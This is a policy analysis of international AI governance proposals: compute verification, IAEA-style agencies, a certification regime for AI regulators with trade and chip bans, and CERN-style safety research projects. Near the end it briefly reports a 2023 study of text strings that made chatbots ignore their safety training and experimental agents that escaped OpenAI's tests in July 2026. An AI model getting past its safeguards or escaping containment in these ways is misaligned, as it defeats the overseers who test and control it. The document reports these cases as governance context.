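Researchers have since described the problem of verification in more detail, but they haven't solved it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024; revised 2025), whose co-authors include Baker and Trager, still lists as unsolved how to verify where a chip is and what it has computed, how to prove that a particular training process produced a particular model, how to classify workloads, and how to make hardware that resists tampering. These are most of the gaps in Shavit's design. Reuel and colleagues call many of the tools they discuss hypothetical and don't claim that anyone can build them. They also warn that governments could misuse chip monitoring to spy on legitimate users of the hardware.

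In 2025, Baker and several co-authors proposed six largely independent methods of verification, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and programs for whistleblowers, so that a cheater who defeated one method might still be caught by another. This is a sensible response to Shavit's difficulties, because an employee can report a forbidden training run even if its transcript is a perfect forgery. Much of the technology still had to be built and tested.

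*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more pessimistic. Arms control relies on physical measurements that experts on each side can check against objective standards, but no comparable method can detect a harmful AI system before it does harm. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings, hasn't produced evidence that all experts would accept. This is a strong argument against verifying that a model is safe, but a weaker one against verifying the size of a training run, since chips, electricity and computing time are physical quantities. A compute monitor could therefore establish that the hypothetical run passed 10²⁵ FLOP much more confidently than anyone could establish that the resulting model was dangerous.

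### Objections to copying the IAEA

Calls for an "IAEA for AI" quickly drew criticism in 2023, much of it from nuclear policy experts. Ian Stewart, a nonproliferation specialist, thought the IAEA's advisory missions were a better model than its safeguards. On these missions, experts visit a country at its invitation and recommend improvements. He is right about harmonizing regulation, where states want to comply and may lack only the expertise. But a state that is hiding something won't invite experts in, so advisory missions can't replace monitoring.

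Bill Drexel and Michael Depp, then at the Center for a New American Security, doubted that states could ever negotiate such intrusive oversight. Ho and colleagues partly share this doubt, citing the difficult negotiations over chemical weapons. The history Baker describes shows that states can change their minds, though slowly. The Soviet Union, fearing espionage, refused inspections in the arms talks that ended in 1972, then accepted them in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. AI developers can train several generations of models in 15 years, so this precedent is only mildly encouraging.

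Rumtin Sepasspour and Harry Law were also concerned about time, pointing out that the IAEA dates from 1957 and that its powers kept growing until 1997. An AI agency that took 40 years to become effective would be of little use. Baker notes that the IAEA could quickly adopt changes that its existing authority allowed, such as new inspection technology, while changes that national legislatures had to ratify took years longer. Baker's lesson is that a new agency should have broad authority from the start, even if it uses little of it at first. However, states are least willing to grant broad authority before anything has gone wrong.

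Divyansh Kaushik and Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons as a false analogy. A bomb has hardly any peaceful use, whereas a trained model can be useful to millions of people and anyone who has the file can copy it. This is a convincing objection to any plan to control finished models as if they were warheads. Shavit makes a narrower comparison, between AI chips and uranium centrifuges, which holds up reasonably well for training because both are scarce machines with permitted and forbidden uses.

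### Speed, participation and scope

Ho and colleagues expected their proposed organization to face three difficulties even if it did not copy the IAEA. The first is that international bodies set standards slowly, while a frontier model can be outdated within a year. They suggest that the organization work with faster expert bodies and a small group of leading AI states deal with urgent risks before others join. A small group can agree sooner, but the countries it leaves out may be reluctant to accept its rules later.

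Countries could still agree quickly on some standards, such as a common method of counting FLOP, which is almost purely technical. *International AI Institutions* cites von Ingersleben's finding that American and Chinese experts readily work together on technical AI standards, even though governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones.

Persuading states to join is harder. Ho and colleagues suggest offering members financial help, technical support, or access to AI and computing power. These incentives would mean much less to the United States, which has most of the chips, than to a country with few. For a powerful state, the main benefit of joining would be knowing that its rivals were following the same rules. It may stay out if it fears that rivals would cheat undetected or that inspectors would learn its secrets. Ho and colleagues think automated monitoring might allow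 closer inspection without exposing secrets, but this would depend on the kind of technology that Shavit found missing.

The organization would also have to decide which AI systems to cover. It could set a compute threshold, but the threshold would become outdated as developers learn to do more with less compute. The organization could lower the threshold to keep up, but it would then need to carry out more inspections. In Shavit's calculations, catching training runs about one-thirteenth the size takes about 13 times as many inspections.

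*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by what systems can do, with no fixed compute threshold. The report comes from the World Internet Conference, a China-based organization with contributors from several continents. A capability-based definition becomes outdated less easily than a compute threshold, but nobody can apply it with certainty until the model exists. An organization that wanted to act during training would still need a threshold to decide which runs to examine.

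### What existed by the end of 2026

States and standards bodies have built parts of this organization, though they have not founded it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish joint standards on AI. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001 of December 2023, describes how an organization should manage the risks of its AI systems, and private auditors certify companies that follow it. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or a customer requires it. The standard covers a company's procedures, so the hypothetical company could be certified without disclosing how much compute it used.

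A network of national AI safety institutes compares methods for testing models and runs joint tests, which could in time produce a common standard for safety tests. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not among them. The institutes have no shared right to demand a model from a company, and they begin testing only once a model exists. They might therefore hear of the hypothetical run shortly before the product went on sale in country C, if the company agreed to a test.

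Since 2025, the OECD has also published reports in which AI companies describe how they follow the G7's voluntary code of conduct. The EU goes further by requiring companies to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. This requirement is the closest thing to the register that Ho and colleagues had in mind, but it covers only models meant for sale in the EU.

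No international body reviews national AI regulators as FATF reviews financial ones. In 2026 the World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries against 22 indicators, but it used only public information and asked readers not to treat the result as a judgment on any country. It found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at evaluating AI systems, verifying compliance and holding anyone accountable. Fewer than 30 percent (at most seven countries) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, so the registry of containment failures that scientists requested in October 2026 would have few national systems to build on.

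| Task | Who performed it internationally in 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Set standards | ISO and IEC, with testing methods from the institutes' network | Binding force and a common compute threshold |
| Help states apply standards | The UN, through a new network for building AI capacity | A set of agreed standards to apply |
| Collect self-reports | The OECD, from companies that volunteer | A register of training runs |
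| Review national regulators | Nobody | Reviewers with access to regulators' files |
| Inspect data centers | Nobody | A treaty, inspectors and reliable chip records |
| Control chips | Nobody; national governments use export controls | A shared directory of owners |

Most of the tasks in the table that nobody performs would produce independent information about training runs. The World Internet Conference wants countries to coordinate verification so that others can check safety commitments and track them over time. The involvement of Chinese companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent suggests the idea has some support in China's AI industry. However, the conference's report does not represent the official position of these companies or their government, and it leaves out military AI. In the hypothetical case, country B could still refuse to show its data center's records to anyone from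 abroad without breaking any international agreement on AI.

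## Certifying jurisdictions instead of companies

In August 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states whose regulation of AI meets an international standard. Certified states would restrict their AI trade with the others. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to face a consequence for keeping foreigners out of their data centers, which they currently do not. The IAIO would not certify companies or AI models, and in its basic form it would not send inspectors into data centers. It is modeled on ICAO, FATF and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which audits how states oversee shipping.

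### How certification would work

Trager and colleagues assume that the leading AI countries will regulate their own developers first and then help others set up similar regulators. Certification would follow in four steps:

1. A group of founding states agrees on minimum standards, mainly for frontier AI that could threaten public safety. States could still differ on matters such as privacy.
2. The IAIO assesses whether each state has written the standards into law and whether it can reliably enforce them.
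3. Certified states refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states.
4. Certified states may also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to uncertified states. A certificate would not guarantee a state access to chips, because exporters would keep their other reasons for refusing.

The IAIO would not impose penalties. Each certified state would write the bans into its own law and enforce them, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does when it bars airlines based in countries whose oversight falls short of ICAO's standards. Similarly, China accepts foreign pilots' licenses only if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's. Because the penalties would come from national law, states could found the IAIO without a treaty, for example as a private non-profit.

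Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a few major states could start the scheme, and that enforcing both bans could be one of the conditions for certification. This condition is meant to prevent free riding. A state that stops buying from an offender bears the cost alone while others share the benefit, so each state would rather leave it to others. Under the IAIO's rule, a state that kept importing AI from an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate, and therefore its access to every certified market.

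The same rule makes the scheme fragile. If a large market left, the remaining members would have to stop buying its AI or abandon the rule, and Trager and colleagues concede that one such departure could lead others to leave. They note that a similar requirement has worked well in parts of maritime regulation.

### Military AI and national inspection

The IAIO would cover all AI except systems that a state builds under its own authority for purposes such as defense and intelligence. One reason for this exception is that private companies were doing most of the leading work. Trager and colleagues cite estimates that American companies invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, and the US government about $3 billion. Governments were also drafting civilian rules already, whereas arms control is slow and often fails. Monitoring methods that regulators first tried on companies might later work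 for military AI.

This exclusion leaves a serious gap in compute monitoring. If country B's defense ministry ran the 20,000 chips in the hypothetical case, no standard would apply to them. States would probably also insist on deciding what counts as military. South Korea's AI law, for example, exempts systems used solely for defense or national security and lets a presidential decree define the exemption (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). A registry of AI chips, which Trager and colleagues recommend exploring, would at least show how many chips a state had placed outside monitoring.

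Under the IAIO, a company's home regulator would test its models and act as a "firewall" between the company and international staff, who might otherwise learn its secrets. Thorough testing can require access to a model's internal workings and training methods, and some states are believed to have used the IAEA to acquire nuclear know-how.

Setting standards could still expose some secrets. To set a sensible compute threshold, the IAIO would need to know how efficient the best training methods are. If a company found a way to train the hypothetical model with a tenth of the compute, the run would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and fall below the European threshold of 10²⁵. The company's government would want its own regulator to know this, but might not want to tell a board that includes rivals. Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing from how the IAEA handles intelligence reports, with nondisclosure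 agreements, access limited to a few staff and private briefings for the director general. They don't expect this to solve the problem completely.

### Who would monitor compute

National regulators would do the monitoring. As one possible standard, Trager and colleagues sketch a system of three licenses:

- A developer would need a license for any model above a compute threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP. It would have to describe the data, training procedure and hardware before it started.
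- A company that trains models above a certain size would need a license of its own, which would depend on its security and its past compliance.
- The operator of a data center with more than, say, 1,000 data-center chips would have to account for every chip it bought, refuse unlicensed customers and projects, and report customers who train frontier models.

The hypothetical run would use 20 times as many chips as the data-center limit and pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day and a half, so it would need all three. A small data center with 999 chips would need no license, but at the same efficiency it could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, and only the developer would have to report the run. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it may be better to measure a data center by its total computing speed, and that regulators should watch for operators who split a run among several sites.

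The IAIO would judge whether country B's regulator operated such a system properly. It would learn about a particular run only if an assessment included its file. It could also track where AI chips are and who owns them. Trager and colleagues make this optional, but it may be the organization's most useful function, because it would let the IAIO check a regulator's claims against an independent record.

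Many countries can't afford a regulator with the necessary skills, so the IAIO would offer to monitor companies for them. The countries would still punish violations themselves. Using this service would save a country the cost of building an agency and keeping its methods up to date, and might get it certified sooner. It might also make the country more credible. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared his agency's inspections to those of an elevator company, which people trust more than a sign saying that the owner inspected the elevator himself.

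But the service weakens the case for keeping inspection national. Country B might want it, since it rents out chips and may have no frontier developer of its own. IAIO staff would then examine a training run that belongs to a company from country A, which would expose A's secrets to the people the firewall was supposed to keep out. The IAIO would also certify states based partly on its own monitoring, so it would have a reason to overlook its own mistakes.

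### If country B had no certificate

Suppose that countries A and C are certified and country B isn't, because it doesn't oversee AI companies. The company could still rent its 20,000 chips in B and train the model there, and the IAIO would probably never find out. But country C would have to block imports of the product. A company that knew this in advance would probably rent its chips in a certified country instead, so the import ban would work mainly by moving training to countries where a regulator would learn about the run before it began and could refuse the license.

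Country A could also intervene if its company license covered training abroad, which Trager and colleagues leave open. The export ban would act even earlier, because the cloud provider in B could not have built its cluster if nobody had sold it the chips. But chips that B bought before the ban would remain useful for years.

Neither ban would stop a company that doesn't need country C's market. It could sell the model in other uncertified states or use it privately. Harm can also cross a border without trade, as when criminals in B use the model to break into a hospital's computers in C. Ho and his co-authors considered harm of this kind the most important reason for international governance. An import ban addresses it only indirectly, by making countries like B less attractive places to train models.

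### When country B would gain by joining

Whether B would join depends on how much trade it would lose. The following calculation uses invented figures, in millions of dollars a year:

- *V* = 1,000 is what B earns from exporting AI products, after costs.
- *s* is the share of those exports that goes to certified states.
- *t* is the share of banned products that certified states manage to identify.
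- *X* = 300 is what B gains from being able to buy new chips. It counts only if certified states ban chip exports.
- *L* = 600 is what B earns by attracting companies with lax rules.
- *K* = 100 is the cost of regulating AI properly.

B gains by joining if

*s* × *t* × *V* + *X* > *L* + *K*

| | All banned products identified (*t* = 1) | Half identified (*t* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Import ban only | B gains if over 70% of its exports go to certified states | B never gains |
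| Import and chip bans | B gains if over 40% go there | B gains if over 80% go there |

On these figures, a small group of founding states could not get B to join by banning imports alone, unless its members were B's main customers. The chip ban matters most where products are hard to trace, because customs officers can count chips more easily than they can find AI inside a product. The monitoring service makes much less difference. If it reduced *K* from 100 to 40, the 70 percent in the first cell would fall only to 64 percent.

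The calculation is too pessimistic in keeping *L* fixed. Companies come to B for its lax rules only if they can sell what they train there, so B would lose some of that business as more markets closed.

It also leaves out how a ban would affect the states that impose it. They would lose little by refusing AI from a small country, but refusing American AI would cut them off from many of the best models. The EU has faced a similar choice over personal data, which companies may send freely to countries whose privacy laws the European Commission has judged adequate. The EU's highest court struck down the arrangement for the United States in 2015 and its replacement in 2020, and both times the Commission negotiated a new one. Certification would therefore probably discipline small states that want to host foreign training runs, but it could hardly compel the United States or China. Those two would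 need to be among the founders, or at least have their own reasons to join.

### Agreeing on minimum standards

Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to start a process that would settle the IAIO's structure within six months. They point to the convention that created ICAO, which 52 governments negotiated in about a month in 1944. But those governments shared an interest in letting aircraft cross borders safely, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation.

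Schwab and colleagues provide some evidence of how much national rules differ. They examined what 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, Japan, India, Brazil and Britain, had adopted or proposed for general-purpose AI by 30 July 2026. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents. That overlap looks like a good start for common standards, although only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law.

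The jurisdictions also disagree about which models to cover. Seventeen define general-purpose AI or some part of it, and 15 of those rely only on a written description of the system or the kind of content it produces. Schwab and colleagues found that only the EU and South Korea add a numerical threshold. The EU's is 10²⁵ FLOP and South Korea's is 10²⁶, so the hypothetical run would count in the EU but not in South Korea. Both thresholds are higher than the 10²⁴ FLOP that Trager and colleagues gave as an example.

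Governments can easily change a number once they want the same thing. A more troubling problem is that national rules are thinnest on threats to public safety, where Trager and colleagues expected the most agreement. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues counted, one concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerned offensive cyber capabilities. Schwab and colleagues left out defense and national security law, which may contain some such rules, and a government that hasn't legislated doesn't necessarily object to a rule. But the founding states would have to write much of the standard from scratch.

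Enforcement capacity would be another obstacle. Eleven of the 20 jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings. Most of the other jurisdictions would fail the second half of the IAIO's assessment. States are unlikely to found an organization that would immediately refuse them a certificate, so the first standards would have to be lenient or allow several years to comply.

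### Judging a state's enforcement from outside

ICAO has audited states' oversight of aviation since 1999. When its auditors conclude that a state may be unable to oversee its airlines properly, they can declare a "significant safety concern". They did so for Thailand in 2015, and Japan and South Korea soon blocked new flights by Thai airlines. Thailand reorganized its regulator and recertified its airlines, and ICAO lifted the concern in October 2017. States also get help fixing the problems auditors find. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and the country resolved its safety concern.

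These cases are better evidence for audits than the statistic Trager and colleagues cite. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers rose enormously, but better engines, radar and weather forecasts also made flying safer, and most of that period had passed before the audits began.

FATF reported that 76 percent of countries complied with its 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012, but also that many still struggled to act effectively on the rules they had adopted. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can easily tell whether money laundering has declined. FATF now also grades countries on 11 practical outcomes, and the IAIO would probably do something similar.

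Countries have good reason to fear FATF's grey list, which names states with weak controls. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being listed reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Much of that pressure comes from banks and investors, who avoid listed countries because of the extra checks and legal risk. A customer in country C who wants a cheap AI model has no such reason to avoid country B, so governments would have to create the pressure through bans.

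Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 review of research on treaties, by Steven Hoffman and co-authors, as evidence that agreements with a trade component are more likely to work. This slightly overstates what the review found. The treaties that consistently worked governed trade and finance, whereas an AI safety agreement would only have trade penalties attached. The review did find that enforcement mechanisms might make other kinds of treaty more effective, which gives the IAIO some support.

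An AI regulator would be harder to assess than an aviation regulator. An aviation assessor can examine maintenance logs and wreckage from crashes, but a careful AI regulator and an idle one may look much the same until something goes wrong. The AI regulator's files may not help much either. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation, 90 of which mention self-assessment, so an IAIO assessor would often have to rely on companies' evaluations of themselves.

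A state can also do more than its written laws show. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but an expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies there take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". An assessor who looked only at statutes would fail Japan and might pass a country that doesn't enforce its strict laws.

Compute monitoring is one of the easier things for an assessor to check. If exporters' records show that 20,000 H100s went to country B, and B's regulator has not licensed any data center that accounts for them, the regulator is either unaware of the chips or hiding them. The assessor could establish this without seeing any company's code. Judging whether the regulator had tested a model well would be much harder.

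### Tracing AI inside a product

In the hypothetical case, the product is the model itself. Country C can require the company to declare where it trained the model. The company could lie, but that would be risky because country A can compare the declaration with the company's payments to the cloud provider in B.

AI used to make another product is much harder to trace. A carmaker might use one model to write software, another to design brakes and a third to answer customers' questions, and nothing in the finished car would show where those models were trained. Yet Trager and colleagues want importing states to require that any AI used to develop a product come from a certified state. Taken literally, this requirement would cover almost everything a modern company makes.

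They compare the problem with forestry, where certified companies trade wood only among themselves and keep records at every step, because certified and uncertified wood look alike. But unlike a log, a model can be copied without limit. A developer in a certified state could also train a new model on the answers of a model from country B (a technique called distillation). The new model would have a clean record and many of the original's abilities.

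Certified states could probably enforce a ban on models that companies sell and on services that run directly on those models. The ban would cover the largest developers, who need to earn back what they spend on training, but it would miss most indirect uses and models that anyone can download for free. In the calculation above, *t* would be fairly high for commercial frontier models and low for other goods.

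### Whether trade law allows the bans

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let a state restrict trade to protect life and health if it doesn't discriminate arbitrarily or use safety to disguise protectionism. They also have broad exceptions for national security. Trager and colleagues conclude that bans based on an agreed international standard would probably be lawful if they reduced the risks from AI. A WTO panel would weigh how important the goal is, how much the ban contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure was reasonably available.

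The last of these is the weak point. Suppose a company in country B tests its models more carefully than anyone in country C. The ban would still exclude the company's products because of what B's government had failed to do. B could argue that C should have examined the company instead, which would restrict trade less and protect people just as well.

The WTO has ruled on a very similar scheme, a United States ban on shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way the United States applied the ban, partly because the United States expected other countries to adopt essentially the same program as its own and kept out shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boats had used approved nets. The United States then accepted programs of comparable effectiveness, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised rules.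 The 2001 ruling is encouraging for the IAIO, which would leave states some choice in how they meet its standards. The 1998 ruling suggests that certified states should give careful companies from uncertified countries some way to sell to them, even though this would reduce the pressure on those countries' governments.

Legal uncertainty is unlikely to decide the matter, because the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. A state that loses before a panel can therefore block the ruling by appealing. For now, retaliation would be a greater risk to certified states than an adverse ruling.

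### Chip controls and market access in 2026

No state had founded an IAIO by the end of 2026, but the United States had used a power that resembles the proposal's export ban, and the EU had given itself one that resembles the proposal's import ban.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, China and other adversaries could not buy, and most remaining countries could import about 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027. Countries in this last group could get more if their governments made agreements with Washington or their data centers met American security conditions. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.

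The US government evidently thought access to chips was valuable enough to bargain with. But its conditions concerned security and relations with the United States, and had little to do with whether a country regulated its AI developers. Country B could have been in the middle group and imported the 20,000 chips for the hypothetical run, well within its limit, without ever checking what they were used for. The rule was also withdrawn within four months, and a government would be unwise to build a regulatory agency in return for an offer that might end so quickly.

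An IAIO would make the offer more reliable by having several exporting states make the same promise. Trager and colleagues suggest copying existing export control groups, whose members agree not to sell what another member has refused to sell. But country B could still buy from suppliers outside the agreement, such as Chinese companies if China stayed out and their chips were good enough. That would reduce *X* in the calculation.

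The EU can close its market to a model regardless of where the company trained it. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine the provider. These powers were due to take effect in August 2026. If country C belonged to the EU, the law would apply to the hypothetical model whether or not country B regulated anything. The EU therefore doesn't need to trace a model's origin or get another state's consent.

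The EU's approach also gives country B no reason to change its laws, since a company that trains there can sell in Europe as long as its own model complies. According to Schwab and colleagues, researchers disagree about how far the AI Act affects what companies do elsewhere. Some think a company can give European customers the full safety documentation and customers elsewhere the bare minimum, because the model, which is the expensive part, stays the same. Others think the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so companies that have signed the code will find it cheaper to use them everywhere. The second view is more convincing for frontier models, which are too expensive to train in two versions. But even if it is right, country B's government would learn nothing new about what companies train in its data centers.

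## Joint research projects and shared access to AI

The bans behind the IAIO would withhold trade and chips. Other 2023 proposals would offer governments and researchers something they lack, either money and computers for AI research or access to advanced AI. People often called both ideas a "CERN for AI", a comparison Gary Marcus had made in the *New York Times* in 2017.

Ho and colleagues assign joint research and shared access to separate bodies. Their AI Safety Project would do technical research on making AI systems reliable and hard to misuse. Their Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced AI and share access to it. The difference matters because sharing a better way of testing models more widely usually increases its benefit, but giving more people a powerful model can increase the harm it does. Neither body would stop others from building AI, unlike projects that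 forbid all rivals.

### The AI Safety Project

The Safety Project would have its own engineers and large computers, and would negotiate access to models with the leading companies. Ho and colleagues expect its founders to be those companies, civil-society groups, and governments already worried about AI, such as the American and British ones. More countries would join later, so that developers around the world would take its results seriously.

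The economic argument is that safety research is a public good. A company that develops a safety method bears the whole cost, but its competitors can use the method for free once the company publishes it, so each company has a reason to spend too little. Members of the Project would share the cost and publish their safety findings, but could jointly own other inventions or license them cheaply to one another, as CERN's members do. Ho and colleagues don't propose a budget or a formula for dividing it.

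CERN's 25 member states pay roughly in proportion to their national income, for a total of more than a billion Swiss francs a year. The other precedent is ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are the EU, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The EU covers almost half of the cost, and members mostly contribute parts rather than money.

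ITER is an encouraging precedent for cooperation between rivals, since the United States, China and Russia all joined, though the project has been slow. Its members signed the agreement in 2006 and hoped to start the reactor in 2016, but under the 2024 schedule research would start in 2034. A safety project could open much sooner because it can buy or rent its chips, but only if its members agree on a site, a budget and security rules faster than ITER's did.

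### The Frontier AI Collaborative

The Collaborative would be a partnership of governments and companies. It could pay developers for access to existing models, fund new ones, or build its own, with money from member states and international development programs. Ho and colleagues argue that commercial AI may serve poorer societies badly. Models may handle their languages poorly or reflect other people's values, and they may cost too much. Developers may also restrict access so tightly, to protect trade secrets, that nobody else can adapt the models to local needs.

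One precedent is Gavi, an alliance of governments, UN agencies, foundations and manufacturers that has bought vaccines for poor countries since 2000. Gavi negotiates in bulk and sometimes promises to buy a vaccine before anyone has made it. In 2009, donors committed $1.5 billion to one such promise, for pneumococcal vaccines. The Collaborative could promise to buy a medical assistant that works in Hausa on a cheap phone, and let companies compete to build it.

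The other precedent is the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank. Since 2019 the agency has stored 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for any member state whose normal supply fails for political reasons. A state that draws on the bank pays for the fuel and must have accepted IAEA safeguards. Donors, including the investor Warren Buffett, gave about $150 million to set up the bank.

The uranium bank shows how an international body can attach conditions to access, but uranium is easier to supply safely than an AI model. The bank's uranium isn't enriched enough for a bomb, and a reactor uses it up. A government that receives a model's weights (its trained parameters) can keep, copy and modify them. A closer equivalent would be a model that members could query but that stayed on the Collaborative's computers, because the Collaborative could then cut off a member that broke the rules.

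Ho and colleagues suggest a second purpose, which they call more speculative. Governments that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI could get access as a reward. A neutral coalition with a strong model of its own might also make an AI race less dangerous, because a country that fell behind would have less to lose.

### Other versions of a CERN for AI

In March 2023 LAION, a German non-profit that publishes training data, called for a publicly funded international facility with at least 100,000 accelerators (chips for AI work). Researchers would use it to build large open-source models and study their safety. At about $30,000 per H100, the chips alone would have cost about $3 billion.

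The Multilateral AI Research Institute had more official backing. The US National Security Commission on AI recommended it in 2021, and researchers at Stanford then made the case for it. The United States would found it with like-minded allies, who would first agree on how to conduct research and share its results. Ho and colleagues thought it might do safety research or even develop frontier AI, but noted that it was still at an exploratory stage.

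Luke Kemp and his co-authors proposed a UN AI Research Organization in 2019. It would mainly build AI in the public interest, for example to help meet the UN's development goals, and would also do basic research under careful conditions. Charlotte Stix, an AI policy researcher, proposed a European project spread across several sites. This arrangement would let researchers stay in their own countries, though several sites are harder to secure than one.

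| Proposal | What it would build | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project | Safety methods and tests | Anyone, once published |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Access to advanced AI, bought or built | Member states and groups that the market neglects |
| LAION's facility | Large open-source models | Anyone |
| Multilateral AI Research Institute | Joint research, including on risks | Researchers from the United States and its allies |
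| UN AI Research Organization | AI for public purposes | UN members, by implication |
| Stix's European project | AI research at several linked sites | European researchers |

Of these proposals, LAION's facility and the Safety Project differ most, although both have been compared to CERN. The facility would make very capable models freely available, while the Safety Project would try to keep such models secret and publish only what it learned from them.

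### Safety research away from the developers

A large safety project might draw researchers away from the companies that build the most advanced systems. Ho and colleagues consider this a serious risk, since people who work close to the developers understand the systems better and can raise concerns inside the company. They suggest that company researchers could hold dual appointments or advise the project part-time.

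Outsiders can do important safety research, though. In July 2023 a team mostly from Carnegie Mellon University found strings of text that made chatbots ignore their safety training. Many of the strings, developed on freely available models, also worked on commercial ones such as ChatGPT. But the agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests in July 2026 were experimental, and outside researchers could have studied them beforehand only if OpenAI had granted access. A separate project would probably be good at finding flaws that many models share, but slow to learn about flaws that first appear in unreleased systems.

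Divyansh Kaushik and Matt Korda, who also rejected the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, doubted that a large project would work. They were responding to calls for a "Manhattan Project" for AI safety, including one by the economist Samuel Hammond in *Politico* in May 2023. The original Manhattan Project had a single goal, a working atomic bomb, whereas AI safety covers many problems, from biased decisions to loss of control, and researchers don't agree on what would count as solving them.

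That is a good argument against a crash program with a deadline, but a weaker one against an institution like CERN, where thousands of physicists use the same machines to pursue different questions. However, CERN exists because a university can't buy just part of a particle collider. It can rent part of a data center, so only experiments that need a very large cluster all at once require something like CERN. One example would be retraining the hypothetical model from scratch to find out when a dangerous ability first appears. Most tests of finished models don't need such a cluster, so ordinary research grants that include computing time might achieve much of the same result.

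### Whether companies would share their models

The Safety Project would depend on companies' willingness to share their most valuable property. A visiting researcher could copy the weights, learn from the design how to build a similar model, or train an imitation on the model's answers. In March 2023 a Stanford team made such an imitation for less than $600 by training a small chatbot called Alpaca on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated. Alpaca followed simple instructions about as well as that model, though it was far less capable than GPT-4.

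Ho and colleagues point out that much research doesn't need the weights. Researchers can design tests, or attack a model to find its weaknesses, by sending it questions over the internet. Interpretability research does need the weights, but older and less sensitive models may be enough. For research that needs more sensitive models, they suggest restricting membership, keeping information in separate compartments and reviewing research internally. Restricting membership would help persuade companies, but it conflicts with the broad membership the Project would need for its results to be taken seriously everywhere.

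Studying large models without anyone's permission has become easier since 2023. Meta published the weights of its largest Llama 3 model, whose training run was almost two-thirds the size of the hypothetical one. But access to the newest closed models now depends on governments as well as companies. According to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*, the US government applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, and Anthropic said it had to restrict access for foreigners. Until October, the US government also kept Britain's AI Security Institute from testing American models early. An international project that relied on American models would therefore need the US government's consent as well as the companies'.

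### Whether access helps poorer countries

A country that is given access to AI may still be unable to use it, as happened with some COVID-19 vaccines. In December 2021, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses from COVAX, the vaccine program that Gavi helped to run, mostly because the doses were about to expire and some countries had nowhere to store them. A rural clinic with free access to a medical model still needs electricity, an internet connection, and staff who can tell when the model is wrong.

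Ho and colleagues accept this. They want the Collaborative to pay for education and infrastructure, work with local businesses, and ask governments what they need. They also doubt that it would do more good than other development programs for the same money. There is probably more reason for this doubt now, because companies give away capable models that anyone can download. If the Collaborative bought general access, it would often be paying for something close to what countries can already get free. It would add more by funding what companies neglect, such as data in languages with few wealthy speakers, or by paying for chips to run free models.

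### Sharing, racing and dangerous capabilities

A model strong enough to be worth sharing may also be dangerous. Ho and colleagues would like the Collaborative's AI to find and fix security holes in power grids and other critical infrastructure, but a model that can find such holes can also help someone exploit them. They suggest excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or admitting only those that have agreed to a wider set of rules.

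Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager argue that sharing could also make AI safer by giving a country that is behind a reason to stop racing. Their example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Similarly, a country with little hope of catching up in AI might accept a share of the leader's technology instead of cutting corners on safety in a race it would probably lose. The leader would keep its lead and face less danger from a reckless competitor. Stafford and Trager also consider whether the leader could share its wealth instead, which would not spread AI capabilities.

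Whether the bargain holds depends on the trailing country's chance of winning the race. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that winning is worth 100 to that country, racing has a downside of 5, and shared access is worth 20. With a 10 percent chance of winning, racing is worth 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5, less than shared access, so the country should take the deal. With a 40 percent chance, racing is worth 35, so it should refuse. In this example the bargain works below a 25 percent chance, so it suits countries that are far behind much better than close competitors such as China and the United States.

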